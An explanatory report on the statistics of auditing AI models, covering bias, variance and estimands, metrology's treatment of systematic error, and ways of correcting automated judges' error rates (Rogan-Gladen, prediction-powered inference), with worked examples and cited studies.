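# Known-bias estimators and tuned estimators in auditing AI models

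## What an auditor measures and how an estimate can be wrong

An audit of an AI model is an examination by someone other than its developer, and much of it is measurement. The auditor wants a number for some property of the model, such as the rate at which it gives harmful answers, its ability to break into a computer network, or the complexity of the function it learned in training. A shopkeeper can test a scale with a certified kilogram, but the auditor has no known true value to check these numbers against, so their accuracy depends on the procedure that produced them.

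A *known-bias estimator* is a procedure for which somebody worked out the direction, limit or size of the error before using it on the audited model. A *tuned estimator* is one whose settings somebody chose after looking at its results, often by whether those results looked plausible. The choice between them matters more as outside audits spread. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators amid doubts about the science. Brookings asked in *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) how to make the results of evaluators' access to models useful.

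### From a property to an estimand

The auditor first has to state exactly which quantity they are measuring. Statisticians call this quantity the *estimand*, and people who work with physical instruments use "measurand" for much the same thing. The *estimator* is the procedure that turns data into a figure for the estimand, and that figure is the *estimate*. The standard reference for physical measurement, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), defines measurement uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement. It covers computational processes as well as physical ones, which includes running a language model through a benchmark (a set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them). *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),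 accordingly treats automated benchmarks as a measurement instrument.

"The rate of harmful answers" is too vague to be an estimand because it doesn't specify which requests count, who decides that an answer is harmful, or how many times the model answers each request. "The share of medical questions sent by users in June for which a panel of three doctors would judge the model's first answer dangerous" is an estimand, or close to one. One possible estimator for it is to draw 1,000 of those questions at random, run the model once on each, have an automated grader mark the answers, and report the share it flags.

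Choices of this sort can change a result substantially. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined public test records for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. On one benchmark, tau2-bench, scores are 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points higher when a task counts as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds than when only a single attempt is allowed. On another, AgentRewardBench, the top agent is Claude 3.7 Sonnet when human experts judge success and GPT-4o when the small model GPT-4o-mini does. Changing the number of attempts changes the question being asked. A company whose customers get one try needs the single-attempt rate, while someone worried about an attacker who keeps trying has more use for the four-attempt rate. The effect of changing the grader is less clear-cut. If the estimand is success as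 judged by the experts, the small model's labels are a flawed measure of it.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

If an auditor repeated the same procedure on the same model many times, with fresh data each time, the results would differ. *Bias* is the difference between their long-run average and the true value. *Variance* measures their scatter, as the average squared distance from their own average. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the results. The standards body ASTM uses the same division for laboratory tests, where the accuracy of a set of results combines a random component with a common systematic error.

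Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4 percent of requests. An auditor samples 1,000 requests at random, and a grader checks the answers. The grader never flags a harmless answer, but it misses one harmful answer in four. On average the auditor will report 3 percent, so the bias is −1 percentage point. The estimate also varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 0.54 points. With 100,000 requests the standard deviation would fall to about 0.05 points, but the bias would still be −1 point.

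To put both kinds of error on one scale, statisticians use the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared distance between the estimate and the truth. Write T for the estimate, θ for the true value and E[T] for the long-run average of T. Any single error then splits into two parts:

T − θ = (T − E[T]) + (E[T] − θ)

The first part is scatter, which averages to zero. The second is the bias, which is the same on every run. Squaring the sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, twice the bias times the scatter, and the cross term averages to zero because the scatter does. What remains is

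mean squared error = variance + bias²

For the auditor with 1,000 requests, this comes to 0.54² + 1², or about 1.29. Its square root, 1.14 points, is the typical size of the error. For the auditor with 100,000 requests, the typical error is 1.00 points, so a hundred times as much data reduces it by about 12 percent.

The formula also shows that a procedure with a small bias can be better than an unbiased one if its scatter is much lower. Statisticians often accept some bias on purpose for this reason.

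An auditor can detect scatter by repeating the measurement, but can still underestimate it. The figure of 0.54 points comes from the formula for coin tosses, which treats each answer as an independent draw with the same chance of being harmful. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that repeated evaluations of language models often vary more than this formula predicts, especially when the models act as agents. Bias is harder to find because repeating the measurement doesn't reveal it. ASTM defines bias relative to an accepted reference value, and a newly released model usually has none.

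### Bias relative to what?

Bias is distance from a target, so a procedure's bias is undefined until someone names the target. The four-attempt score on tau2-bench can be a good estimate of how often at least one of four attempts succeeds, but it is nearly 20 points too high as an estimate of how often a single attempt succeeds.

That case is easy to spot because the two scoring rules have different names. A subtler one arises when a single score serves two purposes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, or performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, or performance on all the potential questions similar to those. Evaluators often report one percentage without stating which they mean.

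In an invented example, a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model always answers the same 120 correctly and fails the other 80. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60 percent. But the questions were drawn from a much larger pool, and another draw could include a few more or a few fewer that the model can answer. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, the 60 percent therefore has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the true figure could easily be 55 or 65. Whether the gap between the two accuracies counts as bias or variance depends on what one imagines repeating. If the auditor reruns the same 200 questions, the result misses generalized accuracy by the same amount every time, so the gap is bias. If each run uses a fresh draw of questions, the result is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors count as variance.

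Keller and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). They compared plain averages with a *generalized linear mixed model*, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. This method estimates both from the whole table of results.

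The mixed model hardly changed the scores, but it did change their stated uncertainty. In NIST's published GPQA-Diamond results, the textbook formula gives margins of error that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it allows for random variation in which questions were drawn, although the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the same formula is valid but gives wider margins than necessary. Asking each question several times narrows the margin, and the mixed model narrows it further, but it requires extra assumptions that the evaluator can only partly check. Two language models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and a buyer who mistakes the first for the second would infer a difference in ability that the data do not support.

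The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation in results for the same question. A set of the tested models averaged roughly 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. Repeated trials of the same question tended to give more consistent results on the table task than on the logic task, and the table questions differed more from one another. An auditor who wants a more precise estimate therefore mainly needs more questions for the table task, whereas repeated trials would help more for the logic task. The estimated difficulty of a GPQA-Diamond question for the language models was only weakly related to the difficulty label its writer had given it.

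All of this helps an auditor account for variance better, but it does much less about bias. If the questions in a benchmark are easier than the ones the auditor cares about, the plain average and the mixed model will both be too high by a similar amount.

An evaluator who knows how the test differs from the target can reduce the error by reweighting the score. Huang simulated four agents on four kinds of task. The test drew 45, 30, 5 and 20 percent of its cases from the four kinds, while the target weighted them equally. The raw score differed from the true target score by 1.84 percentage points on average, and the reweighted score by 1.28. Huang could calculate these errors because Huang had set the true values in the simulation.

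### Settings of the measuring procedure

In machine learning, a *hyperparameter* is usually a setting of the model that an engineer chooses and training does not change, such as the number of layers in the network. Here it means a setting of the measuring procedure that the data do not determine, so the auditor or the test's designer has to choose it.

An auditor has many settings to choose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives third-party evaluators guidance on the wording and format of prompts, the temperature (how random the model's word choices are), the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers, the number of trials per question, the choice of automated judge, and the rule for combining several trials into one score. For a procedure that explores the inside of a network,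 the settings would include the step size of the search.

Some of these settings change the estimand. The Network warns that the rule for combining trials does this, as the four-attempt scores on tau2-bench show. When the evaluator simply averages the trials, their number affects only the variance. A prompt can introduce bias, because a format that suits a model badly will, on every run, keep the score below what the model could do. Temperature does not control scatter completely. The Network notes that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider's servers batch requests.

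Two competent auditors can therefore test the same model on the same questions and get different numbers, with no error in either one's arithmetic.

### A break-even calculation

An auditor might have two procedures that measure the same property in the same units. Procedure A reads 3 units too high on average, a figure its designers established to within 0.5 by testing it on cases with known answers. Its results have a standard deviation of 2. Procedure B's results vary less, with a standard deviation of 1, but nobody knows its bias.

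Without any correction, A's typical error is the square root of 3² + 2², about 3.6 units. The auditor can subtract the 3, however. What remains is the scatter of 2 and the doubt of 0.5 about the correction, and these combine in the same way as before:

√(2² + 0.5²) = √4.25 ≈ 2.06

A's standard uncertainty after correction is 2.06. If the 0.5 is a hard limit on the correction's error, A's typical error is at most 2.06. B has an unknown bias b, so its typical error is √(1² + b²). B does better than A only if 1 + b² is less than 4.25, which means a bias smaller than about 1.8 units in either direction.

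| True bias of B | Typical error of B | Typical error of A, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.06 |
| 1.8 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 5.10 | 2.06 |

The auditor cannot determine from B's output alone which row applies. Fifty runs of B would cluster tightly around 20 if the truth were 20 and B had no bias, but also if the truth were 15 and B read 5 too high. In both cases, the tight cluster makes B look like the better instrument.

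With more data, B needs a smaller bias to be more accurate than A. If the auditor averages 25 independent runs of each procedure, the scatter shrinks to 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, but the uncertainty in A's correction and the bias of B do not change. A's total uncertainty is now about 0.64, and B is more accurate only if its bias is below about 0.6. With unlimited runs, this threshold falls to 0.5, the uncertainty in A's correction.

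This doesn't make A the better procedure in general. Its designers measured the 3-unit bias on other cases, and that figure may be wrong for the model under audit. B's bias may really be 0.2, and its designers may have had good reasons for the settings they chose. But an outsider sees only the outputs and any record of the procedures. Which procedure gives the outsider better evidence, and under what conditions?

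## What it means for a bias to be known

The designers of procedure A knew that it gives results 3 units too high, give or take 0.5. People often know less about an error, perhaps only its sign or a limit on its size. Occasionally they know more, such as how its size changes with the conditions of measurement. Each level of knowledge allows a different kind of conclusion.

### Four grades of knowledge

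Suppose an auditor wants to know how many actions an AI agent takes on average to finish a task, because human reviewers will have to check every action. The logging software records any run longer than 100 actions as 100. Over 1,000 runs, the recorded average is 40.

At the weakest grade, the auditor knows only the *sign* of the error. The log can record a run as shorter than it was but never as longer, so its bias can only be downward. If the recorded average is 40 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the auditor can allow for scatter and claim fairly safely that the true average is at least 38. That is enough to show that reviewers with time for only 30 actions per task can't keep up, but it doesn't show whether reviewers with time for 60 can.

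A *bound* also limits the size of the error. Suppose the agent's own software ends every run at 300 actions, and 5 percent of the runs reached the log's limit of 100. Each of those runs is missing at most 200 actions, so the logged average is too low by at most 5 percent of 200, or 10 actions. If the logged average is 40, the true average is between 40 and 50, apart from sampling error, and reviewers with time for 60 actions per run have enough time on average.

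JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), known as the GUM, explains how to turn such an interval into a single figure. If the measurer has no reason to favour any part of the interval, the best estimate is the midpoint, and its standard uncertainty is half the width divided by √3. Here that gives 45, with a standard uncertainty of 2.9. This form is convenient for later calculations, but it treats all values in the interval as equally likely, which the bound does not. If the long runs all stopped at 110 actions, for example, the true average would be 40.5. The plain interval is therefore easier to defend in a dispute with a developer. JCGM advises collecting more data when an uncertainty of this kind makes up much of the total.

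An auditor who knows the *size* of the error, and how uncertain that size is, can correct for it. Suppose someone repeated a similar set of runs with an unlimited log and found that the original log loses 6 actions per task on average, with a standard uncertainty of 1. The auditor adds 6 to the original 40 and reports 46, with a standard uncertainty of 1.3, which combines the scatter of 0.8 with the uncertainty of 1 in the correction.

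The strongest grade is knowing how the size of the error depends on conditions. Perhaps the log loses 2 actions on short tasks and 10 on long ones, and the figure of 6 is the average over an even mix. If three quarters of the audited agent's tasks are short, the right correction is 4, which gives an estimate of 44, whereas adding 6 would give 46 and overstate the count.

JCGM works through a physical case of this kind, a thermometer calibrated at 11 points between about 21.5 and 26.5 °C. For a reading of t degrees, the fitted correction is

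−0.1712 + 0.00218 × (t − 20)

At 24 °C, near the middle of the range, the correction has a standard uncertainty of 0.0011 degrees. At 30 °C, where nobody tested the thermometer, the formula gives 0.0041 degrees, almost four times as much, and even that figure is valid only if the line stays straight beyond the last calibration point.

### How metrology handles systematic error

The VIM, the standard vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines a *systematic error* as the part of the error that stays constant over repeated measurements or varies predictably (JCGM, 2012). It uses "bias" to mean an *estimate* of that error. In statistics, and here, "bias" means the systematic error itself, which exists whether or not anyone has estimated it. Procedure B from the break-even calculation has a bias in this statistical sense, but nobody has estimated it yet.

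A *correction* compensates for an estimated systematic effect. It can be a number to add, a factor, or an entry in a table. If a grader catches only three in four harmful answers and the reported rate of harmful answers is 3 percent, an auditor would use a factor, dividing 3 percent by 0.75 to get 4 percent.

To *calibrate* an instrument, the measurer first records its readings for standards of known value, with the uncertainties of both, and then uses the relation between them to turn later readings into results. JCGM warns against confusing this with *adjustment*, which means altering the instrument until it shows prescribed readings for given values. Adjustment requires a calibration beforehand and usually another afterwards. Similarly, an evaluator who rewrites a test prompt has altered the instrument, and an error measured with the old prompt may no longer apply.

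The standards need known values as well, and those come from earlier calibrations. A result has *metrological traceability* when a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference. Every link adds uncertainty. Suppose an auditor checks an automated count against the work of trained reviewers, and a panel of specialists has checked the reviewers. If the panel's values have a standard uncertainty of 0.3, and the two comparisons add 0.4 and 1.2, the total is

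√(0.3² + 0.4² + 1.2²) = 1.3

JCGM notes that traceability doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose, or that nobody made a mistake along the way.

Under the GUM, the measurer should make every effort to find significant systematic errors, correct the result for those they recognise, and include the uncertainty of each correction. The GUM's example is a voltmeter that slightly changes the voltage across a resistor when connected to it. The measurer can calculate a correction from the electrical properties of the meter and the resistor, but those values come from other measurements, whose uncertainties carry over into the final result. The corrected uncertainty of procedure A follows the same rule.

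The stated uncertainty can't include an effect that nobody has recognised, although the effect still contributes to the error. A measurer may also suspect an offset without having measured it. JCGM allows the measurer to describe such an offset with a probability distribution that expresses a degree of belief, and to treat it like any other source of uncertainty.

This could reverse the comparison between A and B. Suppose an expert judges that B's bias lies within 3 units of zero, with no value more likely than another. By the recipe for bounds, that adds a standard uncertainty of 3/√3, or 1.73, and B's total becomes √(1² + 1.73²) = 2.0, slightly better than A's 2.06. If the expert says 5 units instead, B's total rises to 3.1 and A is clearly better. The result therefore depends on the expert's limit, which the GUM requires to rest on actual knowledge about the offset. JCGM acknowledges that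 the quality of a stated uncertainty depends partly on the integrity of the people who assign it. Relying on their integrity may be tolerable in a physics laboratory, but in an audit the person best placed to supply the limit often works for the developer.

### Leaving a known bias uncorrected

Suppose procedure A gives a single reading of 20. The standard uncertainty after correction is 2.06, and doubling it gives a margin of 4.1. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value should lie within that margin of the corrected reading about 95 percent of the time. The auditor could report the result in three ways.

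| Reported result | Interval |
|---|---|
| Corrected: 17 ± 4.1 | 12.9 to 21.1 |
| Uncorrected, same margin: 20 ± 4.1 | 15.9 to 24.1 |
| Uncorrected, margin widened by 3: 20 ± 7.1 | 12.9 to 27.1 |

The uncorrected interval with the same margin covers the true value only about 71 percent of the time. Averaging 25 runs shrinks the margin to 1.3, but the interval remains centred 3 units too high, so it covers the true value less than 1 percent of the time.

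Widening the margin avoids this problem but ignores the direction of the bias, so the interval extends 6 units higher than it needs to. JCGM advises against this except in very special circumstances, such as when the correction varies with conditions and working out each one would cost too much. Even then, it suggests applying the average correction and adding the spread around that average to the uncertainty. In the action log, the right corrections for short and long tasks are 2 and 10, so the average correction is 6. Each is 4 away from that average, which raises the standard uncertainty of the correction from 1 to √(4² + 1²), or 4.1.

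Some corrections are too small to bother with. A bias of 3 units hardly matters if the standard uncertainty is 50.

JCGM recommends working out a realistic uncertainty first. Anyone who needs a safety factor can then apply it openly, so that the next reader can remove it. A cautious auditor may instead want to overstate the uncertainty on purpose, as older methods in metrology routinely did. JCGM objects that overstating the uncertainty can also cause harm, for example when a manufacturer throws away good products, and that one usually can't tell in advance whether overstating or understating it is safe.

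### How people come to know a bias

Some biases follow from mathematics alone. To estimate the variance of n results, an auditor might average their squared distances from their own mean. This estimate is too low, averaging (n − 1)/n of the true variance, because results lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With five results, the fraction is 80 percent, so the auditor can remove the bias by multiplying by 5/4, without needing a reference case.

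The proof assumes that the results are uncorrelated. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all five results come from variants of one prompt, the "corrected" figure is on average only half the true variance. Anyone who relies on a proof therefore has to show that their data and software meet its conditions.

Auditors can also learn a procedure's bias by calibrating it on *reference cases*, objects whose true values are known independently. If the true values are 10, 20 and 30, and procedure A averages 13.2, 22.8 and 33.0 over many runs on each, its bias is about 3. This relies on the reference values being right. If the true values were 11, 21 and 31, the bias would be about 2. It also relies on the audited object behaving like the reference cases, which is usually harder to establish.

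An auditor without reference cases can compare the procedure with a better one. They could pick 100 of the audited agent's tasks at random and repeat them with an unlimited log. This has the advantage of measuring the error on the audited agent itself, but it depends on the accuracy of the better method. If the procedure gives 20 and the better method gives 17, the procedure's bias is 3 only if 17 is correct. If the better method's result is 2 too low, the true value is 19 and the procedure's bias is 1.

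JCGM recommends comparing methods and laboratories to find unnoticed systematic effects. It also says the uncertainty of the method itself is perhaps the hardest to evaluate, especially when the method's results vary less than those of any known alternative. Other methods, some not yet invented, might give systematically different results "of apparently equal validity". Agreement between two methods is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because methods that share a flaw will agree.

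### Whether the bias transfers

Calibrating a procedure means measuring its bias on some objects and applying the result to others. When the auditor repeats a random sample of the agent's own tasks, ordinary sampling theory justifies applying the result to the rest. Applying a bias measured on last year's models to a new model is a larger extrapolation, which sampling theory justifies only if the new model is in effect a random draw from the same population.

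Medical laboratories face the same problem. They often calibrate blood tests with a manufactured reference material, which may not behave like patients' blood. The VIM calls a material *commutable* if it does. To test this, a laboratory measures the material and ordinary samples with two procedures, and checks whether the two procedures' results are related in the same way for the material as for the samples. Suppose a routine test reads 10 percent above a trusted method on patients' samples, but only 2 percent above it on the reference material. Even if the laboratory does the calibration perfectly, a correction based on the material removes only the 2 percent, so patients' results still read nearly 8 percent too high.

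JCGM makes a similar point about *validation*, which means showing that a procedure is adequate for a particular use. In its example, chemists can use a procedure on human serum that they ordinarily use to measure nitrogen in water, but they have to validate it for serum first.

The risk of this step depends on the kind of object being measured. JCGM observes that with sets of masses or electrical resistors, the standard and the unknown object generally respond to their surroundings in the same way. Natural materials are harder to analyse chemically because they vary from place to place and contain other substances that can disturb the measurement. A language model seems more like a natural material than a standard mass, because it has many properties besides the one being measured and nobody has a full list of those that affect the result.

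One way to put a number on transfer is to calibrate on several classes of object and see how much the bias varies. Suppose the designers of procedure A had tested it on five families of models and found biases of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units. The average is still 3. But the biases have a standard deviation of 1.58 between families, and their average has a standard uncertainty of 0.71. For a sixth family, the uncertainty of the correction is

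√(1.58² + 0.71²) = 1.73

This replaces the 0.5 in the earlier calculation. A's total uncertainty rises from 2.06 to 2.65, so B is now more accurate if its bias is below about 2.4 units, up from 1.8. The replacement is rough because, according to JCGM, a standard deviation from five observations is uncertain by about 36 percent. Using it also assumes that the sixth family resembles the others as much as they resemble one another, which may be false for a model trained in a new way.

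A statement that a bias is "known" is incomplete unless it gives the conditions under which it applies. In one of JCGM's examples, a voltmeter's specification says the meter is accurate to within 14 millionths of the reading plus 2 millionths of the range, when used on the 1-volt range between one and two years after calibration. A comparable statement about an AI test would name the models, tasks and software versions for which the error was measured, and the date.

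### Three hard cases

Some estimators come with a proof that they converge on the true value as the data grow without limit. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many different answers a model can give to a question, and finds 40 distinct answers in 1,000 draws. With unlimited draws, the count would reach the true number. But one model might have exactly 40 equally likely answers, while another has 40 common answers and 10,000 rare ones that together turn up once in 10,000 draws. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly show 40 answers for the first model, and will do so for the second about nine times in ten. The convergence proof covers both models, but a count of 40 is correct for the first and 10,000 too low for the second.

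Such a proof doesn't make the bias known for any sample size the auditor can realistically collect. A proof that limited the error after 1,000 draws would, but it would need an assumption that rules out models like the second one. The auditor does know the sign of the error here, because a sample can't contain more distinct answers than exist.

The action log becomes a hard case if nothing ends the agent's runs at 300 actions. If the 5 percent of runs that reached the log's limit would each have continued to 10,000 actions, the true average is 535, but the recorded one is still 40. The recorded average is certain to be too low, and there is no limit on how far too low it could be. This bias still deserves to count as known, but only for conclusions in one direction. An auditor can use the log to refute a developer's claim that the agent averages fewer than 30 actions, but can't use it to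 confirm that the average is below 60, however many runs are added. The honest way to report the result is "at least 40", because "about 40" implies a limit on the error that nobody has established.

An estimator can have zero bias and still be nearly useless. Suppose an estimator returns 0 in 999 runs out of 1,000, and 1,000 times the true value in the remaining run. Its average equals the true value, but an auditor who runs it once will almost certainly get 0. The auditor also needs to know how widely individual results scatter. Here the standard deviation is about 32 times the true value, but an auditor who runs the estimator ten times has a 99 percent chance of getting only zeros and seeing no scatter.

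## Correcting the known error rates of automated judges

Auditors can rarely pay people to read every answer a model gives, so they often use a *judge*, a second language model that marks each answer as harmful or harmless. Judges make mistakes, but an auditor can measure a judge's error rates by comparing its marks with human labels on a sample of answers, then use those rates to correct the reported rate of harmful answers. Few biases in AI auditing are as easy to measure, but the judge's error rates may be different on the next model's answers.

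A judge's *sensitivity*, q1, is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its *specificity*, q0, is the share of harmless answers that it passes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests models with prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. It reports that its judge, an ensemble of evaluators, passes 16.4 percent of harmful answers and flags 37.9 percent of harmless ones, so the judge's sensitivity is 0.836 and its specificity is 0.621.

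### How a judge's mistakes bias the rate

Suppose 200 of a model's 10,000 answers are harmful, a true rate of 2 percent, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The judge flags 180 of the harmful answers and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The auditor counts 670 flags and reports a harmful-answer rate of 6.7 percent, more than three times the true rate.

In general, if θ is the true rate and p is the rate the judge reports on average,

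p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

The first term counts harmful answers that the judge catches, and the second counts harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The bias is p − θ, and its direction depends on θ. With the judge above, missed harmful answers and false flags cancel when the true rate is one third. The judge overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. For the MLCommons judge, the errors cancel at about 70 percent, and a model that gave unsafe responses 10 percent of the time would appear to do so 42 percent of the time. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns against reading its absolute rates as precise. To cancel some of the error, it grades each system against a fixed reference using the same judge, but it notes that the error may differ between systems and types of attack.

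### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (q0 + q1 − 1)·θ + (1 − q0)

The reported rate is therefore a straight-line function of the true rate. To recover θ, the auditor subtracts the false flags and divides by the slope:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for disease screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85, or 2 percent, which is the true rate.

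The slope, q0 + q1 − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. Suppose the judge's specificity on the audited model is 0.97, because this model writes harmless answers in a plainer style. The judge flags 180 harmful answers and 294 harmless ones, or 4.74 percent. The auditor, still using 0.95, gets a corrected rate of −0.3 percent. A negative rate is impossible, so the auditor knows that something is wrong. If the specificity had been 0.93, the judge would have flagged 8.66 percent and the corrected rate would have been 4.3 percent, which looks plausible but is more than double the true rate.

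Rare harms make this worse. If only 10 answers in 10,000 are harmful, the same judge produces 9 correct flags and about 500 false ones. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a classifier to search police crash reports for cases of harm in pregnancy, concludes that at rates near one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is almost perfect. The formula also fails when a judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle customer transactions, the judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected rate for that batch is zero or negative, whatever the judge's specificity.

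### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Suppose people label m0 harmless and m1 harmful answers to measure the judge's error rates, and the judge alone marks n others. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The three terms in the numerator are the uncertainties in the judge's reported rate, specificity and sensitivity. Only the first shrinks when the judge marks more answers. For a 95 percent confidence interval, the auditor takes the square root, multiplies it by 1.96, and adds and subtracts the result. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly so that the interval works with small samples.

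In the running example, suppose people label 400 randomly chosen answers, of which about 8 are harmful and 392 harmless, and the judge marks 10,000 more. The standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from about −0.6 to 4.6 percent, and the auditor would cut it off at zero. Over nine tenths of the variance comes from estimating the judge's specificity. The auditor can't tell whether the judge wrongly flags 4 or 6 percent of harmless answers, which is a large difference when the true rate of harmful answers is 2 percent.

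The interval widens as q0 + q1 approaches 1 because the correction divides by J = q0 + q1 − 1. When J is 0.2, a one-point change in the true rate moves the judge's rate by only a fifth of a point. The correction multiplies by five to recover the original change, which also multiplies any sampling error by five. At J = 0, the judge's rate no longer depends on the true rate, so no correction is possible.

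Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations of a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, using 200 human labels and 1,000 judged answers. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates. Intervals built from the judge's raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except near the rate at which the judge's errors cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues also estimated six models' win rates with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. The intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99 percent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

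### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses human labels to learn about the judge. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses them to learn about the audited model directly, with the judge as a supplement. People label a random sample of the model's answers, and the auditor subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its rate on the rest. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

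estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose people find 9 harmful answers in the sample of 400, or 2.25 percent. The judge flags 7.5 percent of the sample but 6.7 percent of the answers outside it, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many harmful answers. Setting λ, the weight on the judge's correction, to 0.25 lowers the estimate by a quarter of the 0.8-point gap, to 2.05 percent. With λ = 0 the auditor ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. The auditor uses a formula to choose the λ that minimises the variance, which shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse. A useless judge therefore does little harm here, whereas it makes the Rogan-Gladen estimate extremely unstable.

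The published variance formulas give these standard errors for the example, with the same 400 random labels and 10,000 judged answers:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.70 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.33 |
| PPI | 1.13 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.62 |

An auditor who used the Rogan-Gladen estimator here would get a better estimate by ignoring the judge's verdicts and reporting the rate from the human labels alone. Even with PPI++, adding the judge's verdicts improves the estimate only about as much as 110 extra human labels would.

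Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also ran simulations with 2,000 answers each, of which 1, 5 or 10 percent had human labels. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tested both methods on real Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90 percent intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, while those from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, so the widest ruled out almost no possible values.

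Spending the whole labelling budget on the audited answers, without a judge, usually works better than using the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Under a condition derived by Lee and colleagues, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85 percent on both to beat human labels alone, even at a true rate of 50 percent, where judges help most. At a true rate of 2 percent, the judge needs about 98 percent on both. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

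Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, made the same comparison for eight models that judged one another's answers, which gives 56 pairs per benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, calibrating the judge needed fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only 6 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, there were no such pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84 percent of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. When most answers are correct, a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate but barely separates right answers from wrong ones. The comparison also favors the judges, because it leaves out the effort of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate them on.

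Unlike PPI, the Rogan-Gladen estimator does not need the calibration set to have the same share of harmful answers as the audited set. PPI requires the labelled answers to be representative of the audited ones, including in how many are harmful, so it would be badly biased if auditors made half the calibration set harmful on purpose, as they often do. Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of mismatch by holding the true rate of correct answers at 50 percent and varying the calibration set's rate from 25 to 75 percent, and only the Rogan-Gladen estimator stayed unbiased. It assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, so in principle an auditor could measure them once and use them for every later model.

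### Reusing one calibration for several models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, where the answer key shows which answers are correct. Two judges read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as an auditor might do with labels for an old model but none for a new one.

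The correction failed completely in biology. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6 percent, but the estimate from one judge, Mistral Large, was 69.9 percent before correction and 24.4 percent after. The true difference between Gemma and Qwen was +4.8 points, but the corrected estimate was −33.0, with a 95 percent interval from −49.3 to −19.4. This happened because Mistral Large accepted 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6 percent of Gemma's.

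Fiedler also derived the size of this error. If the true error rates on the new model are q1 and q0, and the auditor uses q1′ and q0′ from another model, the bias in large samples is

[ θ(q1 − q1′) − (1 − θ)(q0 − q0′) ] / (q0′ + q1′ − 1)

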